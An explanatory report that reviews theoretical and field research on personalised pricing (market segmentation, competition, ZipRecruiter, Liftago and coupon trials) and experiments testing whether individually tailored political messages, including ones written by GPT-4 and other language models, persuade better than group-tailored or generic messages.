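On a graph with consumer surplus along the bottom and profit up the side, these combinations form a triangle. For the 90 shoppers, its corners are perfect personalised pricing (0, 180), the best outcome for buyers (60, 120), and an outcome that is bad for everyone (0, 120). The uniform price (30, 120) lies in the middle of the bottom edge, and the fourth row of the table (0, 150) lies halfway up the left edge.

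The bad corner is the strangest. The shop can reach it with three groups:

- the same group of 60 as before
- a group of 15, with five $2 shoppers and ten $3 shoppers
- the remaining 15 shoppers, who all value the good at $2

The shop earns $60 from the first group at any of the three prices, and $30 from the second at either $2 or $3. If it charges those two groups $3 and the last group $2, only 45 people buy, and each pays the most they were willing to. If it instead charges each group the lowest amount anyone in it would pay, all 90 people buy, and together they pay $60 less than they were willing to. The shop earns $120 either way, so the same data can lead to the best or the worst outcome for buyers.

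The shop can reach a point between two corners by using each corner's pricing on some of the shoppers. For example, if it splits shoppers randomly in half, sets perfect personalised prices for one half and uses the buyer-friendly grouping for the other, it earns $150 and buyers keep $30.

Bergemann and colleagues also claimed that one group per price is always enough to reproduce any outcome. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found counterexamples but showed that the triangle theorem still holds. Kuwahara also showed that one group per price can reach every point of the triangle except in a special case that doesn't apply to the 90 shoppers. Three groups are therefore enough for any outcome in this example. With 90,000 shoppers in the same proportions, each corner can be reached with groups of at least 15,000, so a minimum group size of 1,000 would still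 allow all three.

The theorem assumes a monopolist, buyers who each want one unit, data that can reveal exactly what everyone would pay, and complete freedom to assign buyers to groups. It describes what is possible, not what a shop is likely to do. A shop that knew everyone's value would choose the $180. Reaching the buyer-friendly corner probably requires someone else to control the data. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that gives sellers just enough information to benefit consumers, perhaps under pressure from a regulator. That company would have to treat identical people differently. In the third row of the table, ten of the $2 shoppers, picked at random, pay $1 and the other twenty pay $2.

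A regulator also rarely knows how many people would pay each price. *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown* (Tekdir, 2026) covers the possible outcomes when the regulator knows only which values buyers might place on a good. If 90 shoppers each value the good at $1, $2 or $3 in unknown proportions, and the shop earns $120, the buyers' combined gain (what the good is worth to them minus what they pay) could be anywhere from nothing to $70.

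### When more data always hurt buyers

Real sellers can't learn exactly what each customer would pay, because people with identical data still differ. Farboodi and colleagues model this by letting the seller use data to learn a customer's type, such as her neighbourhood, and giving each type its own demand curve. They look for markets in which any extra information hurts buyers, however much the seller already knows.

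Suppose a shop supplies two neighbourhoods at no cost. In Eastside, 80 people would take the good for free, and ten of them drop out with every dollar added to the price. In Westside, 120 people would take it for free, and again ten drop out with every dollar. The table shows what happens as the shop gets better at telling where a customer lives:

| What the shop knows | Prices | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
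|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 | $500 | $290 | $790 |
| A label that is right two times in three | $4.67 and $5.33 | $502 | $287 | $789 |
| The exact neighbourhood | $4 and $6 | $520 | $260 | $780 |

Buyers lose at every step. At the uniform price, the shop sells to 30 people in Eastside and 70 in Westside. When it learns who lives where, it cuts the price in Eastside and raises it in Westside. Total sales stay at 100, but some units now go to Eastsiders who value them less than the Westsiders who stop buying, so the combined gain to buyers and the shop falls too. Pigou proved in 1920 that dividing buyers has this effect when demand curves are straight lines and the seller serves every group at the uniform price.

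Farboodi and colleagues find that more information always hurts, or always helps, only if three conditions hold:

1. The types' demand curves are not too far apart. The best price for each type must be one that some people of every other type would pay.
2. Every type's demand curve is a blend of at most two basic curves.
3. Those two curves pass a test that adds up three effects of information. It spreads out the prices that people of the same type pay, it gives more of the price cuts to one type than to the other, and it may make the cuts larger or smaller than the rises.

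Splitting customers more finely hurts buyers in a fairly broad class of markets. If the demand curves are shifted or scaled versions of one another and buyers' underlying values have a log-concave distribution (such as the bell curve or the uniform distribution), giving the seller more information about buyers always lowers both consumer surplus and total surplus.

The first condition fails when a uniform price excludes a whole type of customer. Suppose that 240 people in Westside would take the good for free, and ten still drop out for each dollar added to the price. Nobody in Eastside would pay more than $8, and a shop limited to one price does best by ignoring Eastside and charging $12. If it can set separate prices, it still charges Westside $12 but offers Eastside $4. People in Eastside gain $80 of surplus, and nobody is worse off. Zhang's defence of personalised pricing relies on cases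 like this one. The two results are compatible, and which applies depends on whether a market's uniform price excludes a large group of people.

Splitting customers into segments is worse for buyers if the seller can vary quality as well as price. In *Screening and Segmenting*, Bergemann and colleagues study a monopolist that offers each segment a menu, as a streaming service does with its basic and premium plans. A subscriber who would pay a lot for premium keeps some surplus only because she could settle for basic, and the better the basic plan is, the less the service can charge her for premium. If data let the service identify the people who would never buy premium, it can sell them a good basic plan at the highest price they will pay and stop offering it to everyone else. Some divisions can still help buyers, but when demand is elastic enough compared with supply, every division leaves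 them worse off. With only one quality, some division always helps buyers if the uniform price leaves anyone out.

*Third-Degree Price Discrimination Versus Uniform Pricing* (Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub, 2021) proves that a seller forbidden by law to divide its customers at all would keep at least half of its profit if two conditions hold. Each group's profit must be a concave function of price, meaning a curve that never bends upwards, and the amounts people would pay must cover the same range in every group. A single price halfway between the cost and the most that anyone would pay is then enough to secure half the profit. Without these conditions the loss can be much larger. Suppose 1,024 people value a good at $1, 512 value it at $2, and so on, halving the number and doubling the value until two people value it at $512. A seller with ten separate prices and no costs earns $10,240,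 while the best uniform price earns $2,046.

### Rival sellers

Most work on personalised pricing under competition builds on the model in Thisse and Vives's *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy* (1988). In a simple version, two cafés stand at opposite ends of a one-mile street, coffee costs nothing to make, and customers would pay a dollar to avoid walking a mile. If customers are spread evenly along the street and each café charges all its customers the same price, both charge $1.

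If the cafés know where everyone lives, they compete for each customer separately. A woman living a quarter of a mile from the left café is three-quarters of a mile from the right one. The right café offers her coffee at cost, which is zero, so the left café can charge her only for the half-mile of walking she saves, or 50 cents. Prices range from $1 for someone next door to a café to nothing for someone in the middle. Nobody pays more than before, and the average price is 50 cents. Thisse and Vives also let the firms commit in advance to a single price, but both still choose to discriminate, even though they might earn more if neither did.

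The result that nobody pays more depends on customers living evenly along the street. Suppose they become steadily more common towards the middle. The uniform price drops to 50 cents, because a café that undercuts its rival now wins more customers, but the personalised price at each address stays the same. The quarter of customers who live closest to a café pay more than the uniform price, up to twice as much. The other three-quarters pay less, and the average personalised price falls to 33 cents.

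*Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) extends this to any number of firms and a wide range of tastes. If everyone would buy from some firm at the uniform price, personalised prices lower firms' profits and benefit buyers as a whole, again assuming log-concavity. Buyers who see two products as near substitutes gain, while those with a strong favourite lose. A rich buyer who likes several products a lot may therefore pay less than before, which complicates the claim that personalised pricing charges the rich to help the poor.

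The effect can reverse when some people go without at the uniform price. Suppose a product costs $4 to supply. With personalised prices, a buyer who values her favourite at $10 and a rival product at $9 pays $5, which is the cost plus the $1 difference in value. If she values the rival at $3, no rival can profitably sell to her, and she pays $10. When costs are high, many buyers are in the second position and each firm is close to being a monopolist. Even before costs get that high, firms with personalised prices pass on a cost increase in full, while firms with uniform prices absorb part of it.

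Rhodes and Zhou simulated markets with two firms to see how many people have to go without the product before personalised pricing stops hurting firms and helping buyers. With one common distribution of tastes, firms gain from personalised pricing once about 11% of people go without at the uniform price, and buyers as a whole lose once about 18% do. With another distribution, the thresholds are 18% and 29%. This supports CCIA's claim about groceries, which nearly everyone buys, but not a similar claim about products that many people can't afford.

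Their main model also assumes that every firm knows every buyer's tastes perfectly. If only some firms have the data, buyers can do worse than if every firm or no firm had it, so a legislature might help buyers by making a firm share its data or by stopping it from personalising. But if firms can freely enter the market, personalised pricing attracts the efficient number of firms, and buyers gain in the long run.

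Firms can hurt some buyers by knowing just one fact about each person, whether she compares prices. Suppose two shops sell the same good, a quarter of shoppers always go to the first, a quarter always go to the second, and the rest buy wherever it is cheaper. If the shops can't tell these groups apart, both switch unpredictably between high and low prices, and loyal customers benefit from the low ones. If the shops can tell them apart, loyal customers pay the monopoly price and everyone else pays only what the good costs the shops.

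In a hypothetical market where each shopper buys 2 − p units at price p and supply costs nothing, letting shops distinguish loyal customers from those who compare prices leaves profit at 50 cents per shopper but cuts consumer surplus from about $1.44 to $1.25. Tekdir (2026), in *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers*, shows that separating the two groups is the worst outcome for buyers at any given level of industry profit. Separation can still leave buyers better off than uniform pricing if one shop has far more loyal customers than the other, because that shop would otherwise often charge everyone the monopoly price. Since the shops need only a few large groups, a ban on individual targeting would leave this practice legal.

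The competition models also assume that rivals set prices independently. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* models two firms that predict whether a customer's demand is high or low, and proves that expected consumer welfare falls as their predictions become more correlated. The firms then charge the same price more often, so a customer gains less from having two offers.

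### Restricting who shares a price

Anti-discrimination rules limit how a seller can divide its customers. In *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, Strack and Yang (2025) study a monopolist that knows what everyone would pay but must offer two protected groups the same distribution of prices, at least among people who cost the same to serve. The seller can comply by pairing each member of one group with a member of the other and charging both the same price. If it pairs a shopper who would pay $2 with one who would pay $3, it earns $4 at a price of $2 but only $3 at a price of $3, so it charges $2 and the second shopper pays $1 less than they would have been willing to. If it pairs a shopper who would pay $1 with one who would pay $3, it earns more by charging $3, and the first shopper doesn't buy.

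The seller profits most by pairing buyers who would pay middling amounts with each other, and buyers who would pay the most with buyers who would pay little. The highest-value buyers then pay the most they are willing to, the lowest-value buyers get nothing, and only those in between keep any surplus. Either group may gain more, including the one the law was not meant to protect. A stricter rule, which also requires both groups to buy equally often and at the same prices, hurts the group that tends to pay less. Such rules may be worth having for other reasons, but a seller can still tailor prices almost to the individual.

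Buyers get much stronger protection if they can choose their own group. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination*, give the example of Steam, an online computer game shop that sets prices by region. A customer can pay a poorer country's lower price by using software that makes her seem to be there.

If the 90 shoppers could switch groups freely, perfect personalised pricing would collapse. A $3 shopper could save a dollar by joining the thirty $2 shoppers, because the shop would earn $62 there by still charging $2, but only $3 by charging $3. The other $3 shoppers would have the same reason to move. The buyer-friendly grouping, however, would last. If a $3 shopper moved from the smaller group to the group of 60, the shop would raise the price there from $1 to $3, because it would earn $63 instead of $61. She would lose the dollar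 she had saved in her old group.

Kuang and colleagues prove that the same holds for any mix of values. When nobody can gain by switching groups, the monopolist earns exactly its uniform-price profit, consumer surplus lies between the uniform-price level and the best corner of the triangle, and nobody is worse off than under a uniform price. In the example, profit is $120 and consumer surplus is $30 to $60. Their main result assumes that switching is free, that the seller must charge everyone in a group the same price, and that buyers can predict how prices will respond. Shoppers can hardly switch out of a group if a secret model put them there, so the result offers some support for making sellers publish their criteria, provided that people can change whether they meet them.

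When sellers compete, buyers can protect themselves by controlling what each seller learns. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (2019) models buyers who choose what to reveal to each firm. On the cafés' street, people near the middle would tell both cafés where they live, while people next door to one café would tell only the other. The far café then offers them its lowest price, and the near café has to keep its own price down because it can't tell exactly how close they live. Every buyer is better off than under uniform pricing, including the people closest to the cafés, who would pay more if both cafés knew their addresses. This result assumes that everyone buys, that tastes are symmetric and log-concave, and that buyers can prove what they disclose to one seller while keeping it from another.

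## What field studies of personalised pricing found

In theory, more targeted pricing can help or hurt buyers, so its effect in any real market has to be measured, and few researchers have had the data to do that. Two teams tested individual prices or discounts on real customers, and others simulated them from purchase records. In the studies that estimated the effect on buyers, buyers as a whole were worse off than under uniform pricing, although in two of them about six in ten were better off.

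### Two experiments at ZipRecruiter

The most detailed evidence comes from Dubé and Misra's work at ZipRecruiter. For a month in late summer 2015, 7,867 new employers who reached the payment page each saw one of ten monthly fees between $19 and $399. Raising the fee from the usual $99 to $199 cut sign-ups by only about a quarter, so the site had been charging much less than it could.

The model that Dubé and Misra trained on these results used 12 facts that employers gave when they registered, such as their state, the type of job and the benefits on offer. Serving one more employer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so its revenue is effectively its profit. The model predicted these averages per employer reaching the payment page:

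| Pricing | Monthly fee | Share signing up | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best uniform fee | $327 | 12% | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalised fees | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalised fees, capped at $499 | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93.28 |

At the old $99 fee, the predicted profit was $25.09. The best uniform fee raised it by 55%, and uncapped personalised fees added another 19%.

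That autumn, Dubé and Misra tested the model on new visitors. About 5,300 smaller employers saw a fee of $99, $249 or a personalised amount, which ZipRecruiter capped at $499 and rounded down to end in a 9. The site earned $22.57 per employer at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalised fees, close to what the model had predicted. Personalised fees earned 10% more than $249, a lead that would appear about 7% of the time if the two were equally profitable. The test did not include the $327 fee or uncapped personalised fees, so the 19% gain remains a prediction.

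The loss to buyers is also an estimate. Without a cap, personalised fees cut consumer surplus by 25%, or $24 per employer, while adding less than $8 to profit. But about a quarter of those fees were above $399, the highest fee tested in the first experiment, so the estimate relies on extrapolating how employers would respond to them. ZipRecruiter's managers said they were unlikely to charge more than $499, and with that cap surplus falls by only 2%. Compared with the uniform fee of $249 that ZipRecruiter adopted, the capped fees cut surplus by 11%.

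The best-known finding, that over 60% of customers pay less under personalised pricing, also depends on the price used for comparison. The model set fees below $327 for 63% of employers. The median personalised fee was $277, so at least half of employers would have paid more than $249, and all of them would have paid more than the original $99.

The employers that gained tended to be small firms hiring part-time staff, and those that lost tended to offer more job benefits. Someone who cares about how surplus is shared might therefore prefer personalised fees even though they reduce the total. Suppose two employers' surpluses change from $20 and $180 to $50 and $100. The total falls from $200 to $150, but the geometric mean, which gives more weight to small amounts, rises from $60 to about $71. Uncapped personalised fees at ZipRecruiter were 1% better for employers than the $327 fee by the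 geometric mean, and 39% better by the harmonic mean, which gives small amounts even more weight.

These results come from one company whose customers are businesses. Dubé and Misra did not model competition or a long-term backlash from customers who think the fees are unfair. They also assumed that employers would keep answering the registration questions truthfully. That assumption is plausible at ZipRecruiter, because the site uses the same answers to find suitable candidates, but a shopper who lies about her income to get a discount usually loses nothing.

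### Whether finer data made buyers worse off

Dubé and Misra also simulated rules that would limit which facts ZipRecruiter could use. They sorted the facts into six kinds: state, job category, benefits, employment type, company type and number of vacancies. They calculated the most profitable fees for 62 combinations of these, without the cap. In each simulation, ZipRecruiter kept its full demand model but had to estimate the facts it couldn't use about an employer from other employers whose permitted facts were similar.

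All 62 combinations of facts left employers with less surplus than the uniform $327 fee. The smallest loss was 13%, from using only employment type and number of vacancies, and the largest was about 30%. Using all six kinds of fact cut surplus by 25%, which was less than the loss from several combinations that used fewer.

Letting the seller use more information sometimes helped employers. When the fee depended on the benefits an employer offered, also basing it on company type and number of vacancies raised surplus by almost $1 per employer. When it depended on job category, adding employment type, company type and number of vacancies raised surplus by more than $1 per employer. But letting the seller use state or job category reduced surplus. The share of employers who gained stayed between 59% and 62%.

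The ZipRecruiter study is the closest any field study comes to testing a ban on individual targeting, and its results for consumer surplus give such a ban little support. A fee based only on job category, which is a group price, was worse for buyers than a more finely tailored fee. Which facts the seller used mattered more than how many, though on average surplus fell as the seller used more of them. In its 2026 draft policy, the FTC interprets the limited research as suggesting that consumers are less likely to benefit as personalised pricing becomes more sophisticated. The ZipRecruiter results fit that pattern on average, but not each time the seller used more facts.

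A ban on inferred traits would not have affected ZipRecruiter, since employers had declared every fact the model used. Other sellers may gain more from data that people don't declare. Shiller (2020) estimated that Netflix could have raised its profit by 13% by setting prices from people's web-browsing histories, but by only 0.25% using demographic facts such as age and income.

*Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (Shiller, 2016), an earlier version of the study, uses data from 2006, when Netflix rented out DVDs by post. The data cover 61,312 computer users and their visits to 4,788 websites. Under the model's prices, people who visited Amazon or Wikipedia would have paid more, a pattern that few customers would guess. Consumer surplus would have fallen by 1.8%, and some people would have paid nearly double what others did. The profit figures differ slightly from those in the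 later version.

Netflix never charged these prices. Its actual prices hardly changed that year, so Shiller could not observe how people responded to different prices and had to assume that Netflix's existing prices maximised its profit. The 2020 version of the paper also examines two rules meant to prevent price gouging and finds that they would help consumers modestly at best.

### Individual coupons against group coupons

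*Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025) reports a trial that directly compared individual targeting with group targeting at a large American home-decor retailer, which emails its customers a daily coupon for 10%, 12%, 15%, 17% or 20% off. The retailer's old system sorted customers into rough clusters, mostly by how long they had been customers and how much they spent, and generally sent everyone in a cluster the same coupon. The new program used 61 facts about each customer, including which emails they had clicked and how often they had looked at their basket, to choose the coupon expected to bring in the most revenue from that person.

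In May and June 2024, the retailer randomly assigned half of its 20 million customers to each system, with the same discount budget. Over 11 days, the new program brought in 4.5% more revenue and 5.6% more profit. It sent 12% more of the 12%-off coupons, but revenue from those coupons tripled. Baek and colleagues conclude that the program gave small discounts to people who would have bought anyway and large ones to people who needed a bargain.

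The program also took account of what each customer had seen recently. The retailer sent random coupons every day to a separate group of 150,000 customers. Those who had seen nothing better than 15% off in the past five days were well over 50% more likely to buy than those who had seen a better offer. Baek and colleagues then worked out the most profitable schedule for a customer who remembers the best offer of the last few days. The schedule repeats poor coupons until the customer has forgotten the good one, then sends another good one. With a three-day memory, the best cycle could be three days of 15% off, three days of 12% and one day of 20%.

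The trial did not measure whether customers were better off. If both systems spent their full discount budgets, the higher revenue implies that customers got a slightly smaller average discount per dollar of goods. But they also bought more, and some got discounts that the old system would not have given them.

Better clusters might have achieved part of the 4.5% gain without targeting individuals, because the old ones were crude and mostly ignored recent behaviour. The new program chose among only five coupons for about ten million people, so each coupon went to about two million people on an average day. A rule requiring at least 1,000 people per price would have allowed the program if the regulator counted everyone who got the same discount.

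### Personal data and market power

ZipRecruiter's customers and the riders in a study of taxi fares would have lost much more from a company learning to charge a higher price than from its use of personal data. In *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025) studied Liftago, a taxi app in Prague on which nearby drivers bid for each trip. Riders choose between bids that differ in price and waiting time, and Liftago takes 10% of the fare.

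These choices reveal how much each rider would pay to avoid waiting. Buchholz and colleagues used 1.9 million ride requests to estimate every rider's sensitivity to price and to waiting. They then simulated what would happen if Liftago set the fares and the drivers' pay itself. The table covers evening trips on the most common route:

| | Current auction | Uniform pricing | Personalised pricing | Price by waiting time |
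|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that end in a ride | 62.6% | 47.1% | 50.5% | 47.8% |
| Liftago's profit | $417,000 | $1,171,000 | $1,262,000 | $1,179,000 |
| Drivers' profit | $1,093,000 | $259,000 | $293,000 | $249,000 |
| Riders' surplus | $1,109,000 | $739,000 | $722,000 | $751,000 |

Under uniform pricing, fares depend on drivers' costs but not on anything about the rider. Replacing the auction with uniform pricing costs riders $370,000, and personalised fares cost them another $17,000. So about 96% of their total loss comes from Liftago taking control of fares. Drivers also lose most of their profit under uniform pricing, and personalised fares give them back a little of it because more people take a ride.

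Personalised pricing leaves 62.5% of riders better off than uniform pricing does, and a majority also gained at ZipRecruiter. According to the summary in Microeconomic Insights, surplus nearly triples for the riders most sensitive to both price and waiting, and roughly halves for those least sensitive to both.

The last column shows fares that are higher for cabs that arrive sooner but the same for every rider. This is second-degree price discrimination, so a ban on personalised pricing would leave it legal. Riders do better than under either uniform or personalised pricing, although Liftago gets only about 9% of the extra profit it would make from fully personalised fares.

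The simulation assumes that drivers would accept lower pay without leaving. That is reasonable for Liftago, which provides a small share of drivers' income, but not for a platform they depend on. The simulation also assumes that the company knows exactly how sensitive each rider is, so a real program would probably earn less from personal data.

ZipRecruiter fits the same pattern, with about two-thirds of the predicted rise in profit, from $25.09 to $46.57 per employer, coming from a better uniform fee. A month after the first experiment, the company raised its fee for everyone from $99 to $249. A ban on individual targeting would have allowed that increase, which supports Zhang's view that the larger problem is monopoly.

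### Estimating losses from sales records

All the estimates of surplus above rely on a model of how people would respond to prices they never saw. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare*, propose a method that needs only the prices a seller charged and the quantities it sold before and after it began to discriminate. The method assumes that the seller is a monopolist that always picks its most profitable prices, that its costs are constant, and that what people want doesn't change. Those assumptions limit what the demand curves could have been, and so how much buyers could have gained or lost.

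The made-up shop sold 100 units when it charged Eastside and Westside $5 each, then sold 40 units to Eastside at $4 and 60 to Westside at $6. Westside can't have wanted more than 72 units at $5, because otherwise the shop would have earned more by keeping that price there than the $360 it earned at $6. Similar limits at every price between $4 and $6 together imply that buyers lost between about $24 and $38 in total. The true loss was $30. A regulator with a seller's records could use this method to find out whether buyers had clearly lost, without running an experiment.

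### How common personalised prices are

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many sellers personalise prices. Dubé and Misra quote a 2015 report by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, which found that examples "remain fairly limited". In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies that sell pricing and customer-analysis tools to hand over information about those tools. The FTC's staff research summaries, published in January 2025, drew on documents from six of the companies: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, PROS, Bloomreach and Revionics.

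The tools ranged from programs that set one price for a group of shops to programs that decide which promotions one person sees. In one hypothetical example, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a special offer because it expects them to buy anyway. In another, a betting website shows a pop-up to a visitor whose cursor moves towards the button that closes the page. Some of the companies objected that their tools were not designed to set individual prices.

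The commissioners voted 3–2 to release the findings, according to the FTC's press release. Andrew Ferguson, whom The Record described at the time as the agency's incoming chair, voted against. In his *Dissenting Statement*, Ferguson (2025) complained that the agency was publishing "early impressions" and hypothetical cases instead of robust findings, to meet a "nakedly political deadline". He noted that staff had yet to identify "more definitive impacts to prices". His criticism is fair if the summaries are used as evidence of how common personalised pricing is, since a tool's ability to target a customer does not show that any shop uses it that way. But it does not show that the practice is rare, and Ferguson had voted to begin the study. Nineteen months later, the FTC still wrote in its draft policy that the extent of personalised pricing "is not well understood" and that its effects on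 consumers are unclear.

Personalised discounts are better documented than personalised list prices. Baek and colleagues cite published accounts of them at Lyft, Alibaba's livestream shopping service and Meituan, a Chinese company that offers different users different discounts on bike passes. Shiller notes in a 2016 paper that firms often present a personalised price as a customised coupon that applies automatically. Comparing only list prices would miss these discounts.

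Personalised list prices can also be hard to recognise. Shiller (2022), in *Discreet Personalized Pricing*, describes how a seller could set its posted price to suit the customer who has just arrived and then leave it unchanged for a while. Anyone else who checked during that time would see the same price, and the later change would look like ordinary dynamic pricing. Shiller adds that pricing algorithms may do this without anyone intending it.

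## Whether tailoring to one person persuades better than tailoring to a group

Supporters of a ban on individually targeted messages often assume that tailoring a message to one person makes it more persuasive than tailoring it to a group. Cambridge Analytica sold its services on the same assumption. Researchers can test it by randomly assigning people different messages and then asking their opinions.

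An experiment that could inform a ban would compare one message for everyone, a message tailored to one common trait, and a message tailored to many traits of one person. If tailoring to many traits worked no better than tailoring to one, campaigns would lose little persuasive power by having to address groups. Few experiments include all three, and the strongest results for tailoring tend to come from experiments that leave out the best message for everyone.

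### Choosing an advertisement by one trait or by four

Tappin and colleagues (2023) ran one of the few experiments that make the full comparison. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes its two stages. In 2022 more than 23,000 people either read basic facts about a policy or watched one of many video advertisements about it. The policy was either the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, or universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Tappin and colleagues trained a model on the results.

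They then tested several campaign strategies on more than 5,000 people. Some saw an advertisement picked at random, some saw the one that had worked best overall, and some saw one the model picked for them based on one to four characteristics, such as ideology, age and moral values. A control group again got only the basic facts.

Choosing which advertisement to show people based on one characteristic was about 70% more effective at changing support for a policy than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Using several characteristics was no more effective than using one. The 70% is relative, so if the best advertisement raised support by 3 percentage points, one chosen by a single characteristic would raise it by about 5.

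The advantage of targeting also varied a lot between the two policies. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recall that even randomly picked advertisements changed opinions about basic income, while only targeted ones clearly changed opinions about immigration. Targeting helped less in a second experiment, which imitated a less common kind of campaign.

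### Why extra traits can add nothing

Tailoring helps only if people differ in which message works best on them. In a made-up case, a campaign has two advertisements, and half of its audience is under 45. The table shows how far each advertisement raises support, in percentage points:

| Advertisement | Under 45 | 45 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

A campaign that can run only one advertisement picks A and gains 6 pp. If it knows people's ages, it can show A to the younger half and B to the older half and gain 7 pp. But if B moved older people by only 3 pp, A would be the better choice for both halves, and knowing people's ages would not help the campaign, even though A would still work twice as well on the young.

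Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) that researchers disagree about how much groups differ in their reactions to the same message.

A campaign also has to find the differences, which gets harder with every trait it adds. Suppose it tests ten advertisements on 10,000 people, and opinions on the 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, meaning a typical person is about 25 points from the average. Each advertisement reaches 1,000 people, so their average opinion has a typical sampling error of 0.8 pp. Splitting people by one yes-or-no trait raises the error in each group to 1.1 pp. Splitting them by four traits creates 16 groups of about 62 people per advertisement and raises the error to 3.2 pp. That is probably larger than most real differences between the advertisements, so the campaign would often pick the wrong one. A statistical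 model can reduce the error by assuming, for example, that age matters equally for men and women, but then it can't discover that a message works only on older women.

David Rand, who worked with Tappin, says in the MIT News article that sellers have an easier job than political campaigns. A company that advertises widgets finds out who bought one and can keep improving its targeting, while a campaign rarely learns what a voter thinks or how she voted.

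Targeting messages on more traits made them more effective in *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities*, which tested messages that encourage people to choose efficient light bulbs. With ten traits, the average energy intensity of people's choices (lower is better) was 1.86 for targeted messages and 1.87 for the best single message. With twenty traits, it was 1.84 against 1.88. An improvement of 0.01 can correspond to a cut in energy use of more than 0.5%, so the extra ten traits made a meaningful difference.

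Targeting by a single trait can persuade fewer people than sending everyone the same message if the trait poorly predicts how people respond. *Causal machine learning reveals heterogeneous effects of loss versus gain framing* uses a field experiment on 18,288 customers to estimate how many would add to their retirement savings after a message that stressed either losses or gains. Sending everyone the loss message would have persuaded 829 people. Sending women the loss message and men the gain message would have persuaded 783, slightly fewer than choosing the messages at random.

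### Messages that GPT-4 wrote for each reader

Tappin and colleagues chose from existing advertisements, so their results may understate what a campaign could do with a message written for one person. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write such messages. The 8,587 participants reported their demographic and political traits, and a web application inserted up to nine of these into GPT-4's instructions while each participant waited. GPT-4 then wrote about 200 words on one of four political issues.

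Some participants got a message tailored to their real traits, some got one tailored to the wrong traits, and others got the "best message", which GPT-4 wrote without any information about the reader. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinions compared with a control group. The average gives more weight to the issues with more precise estimates.

| Issue | No tailoring | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to wrong traits |
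|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average | **6.20** | 4.83 | 3.12 |

Tailored messages did significantly worse than untailored ones on China and NATO, and the difference was not significant on the other two issues. On digital privacy, tailored messages appear to beat the untailored message, but messages tailored to the wrong person did just as well, so the advantage can't have come from knowing the reader.

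On average, the untailored messages did 1.4 percentage points better, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But the experiment was large enough to make a big advantage for tailoring unlikely. The reported p-value implies a plausible range from tailored messages doing about 3.6 points worse to doing about 0.9 points better.

The number of traits made no significant difference either. Each additional trait changed the effect by an estimated 0.13 pp, which would add up to about 1 pp between one trait and nine, but the uncertainty allows anything from a small loss to a gain of about 2.6 pp. The experiment therefore gives weaker evidence on whether using more traits helps than on whether tailoring helps at all.

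Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what particular kinds of Americans believe. Or it may have known the typical view of, say, young Democrats and written for a stereotype, which could put off actual young Democrats. Two other results are consistent with clumsy tailoring. Readers of tailored messages were 3 points more likely to guess that an AI had written them. They were also 4.3 points more likely to say that the message would appeal to someone somewhat like themselves, so some noticed that it was meant for people like them but were no more persuaded.

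The psychologists Teeny and Matz warned against taking these results as proof that AI can't make personalised messages more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts agree in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). Hackenburg and Margetts had tested demographic traits with one model and one way of instructing it, and they expected other experiments to find an advantage from personalisation.

### Personality, psychology and better models

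Teeny and Matz had found such an advantage themselves. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, these messages had significantly more influence than ones ChatGPT had not personalised. The four studies were made up of seven sub-studies, which averaged about 255 participants each. Samples of that size give imprecise estimates, and the estimates that reach statistical significance often exaggerate the effect.

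Other experiments found little or no advantage from tailoring. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues compared a generic message, a microtargeted message and an interactive exchange on controversial American issues. Opinions moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither microtargeting nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

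By far the largest test is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation:

- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the participant's written explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
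- They trained models on earlier conversations that came with people's opinions, explanations and nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party.
- They trained a second model to predict, from the same information, which of several possible replies would persuade this participant most, and sent that reply.

Personalisation added 0.43 pp on average across all three, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without it moved opinions by 8.5 pp. Someone who starts at 50 on the scale would therefore end at about 58.5 after an ordinary persuasive conversation and about 58.9 after a personalised one. No method added more than 1 pp in any experiment.

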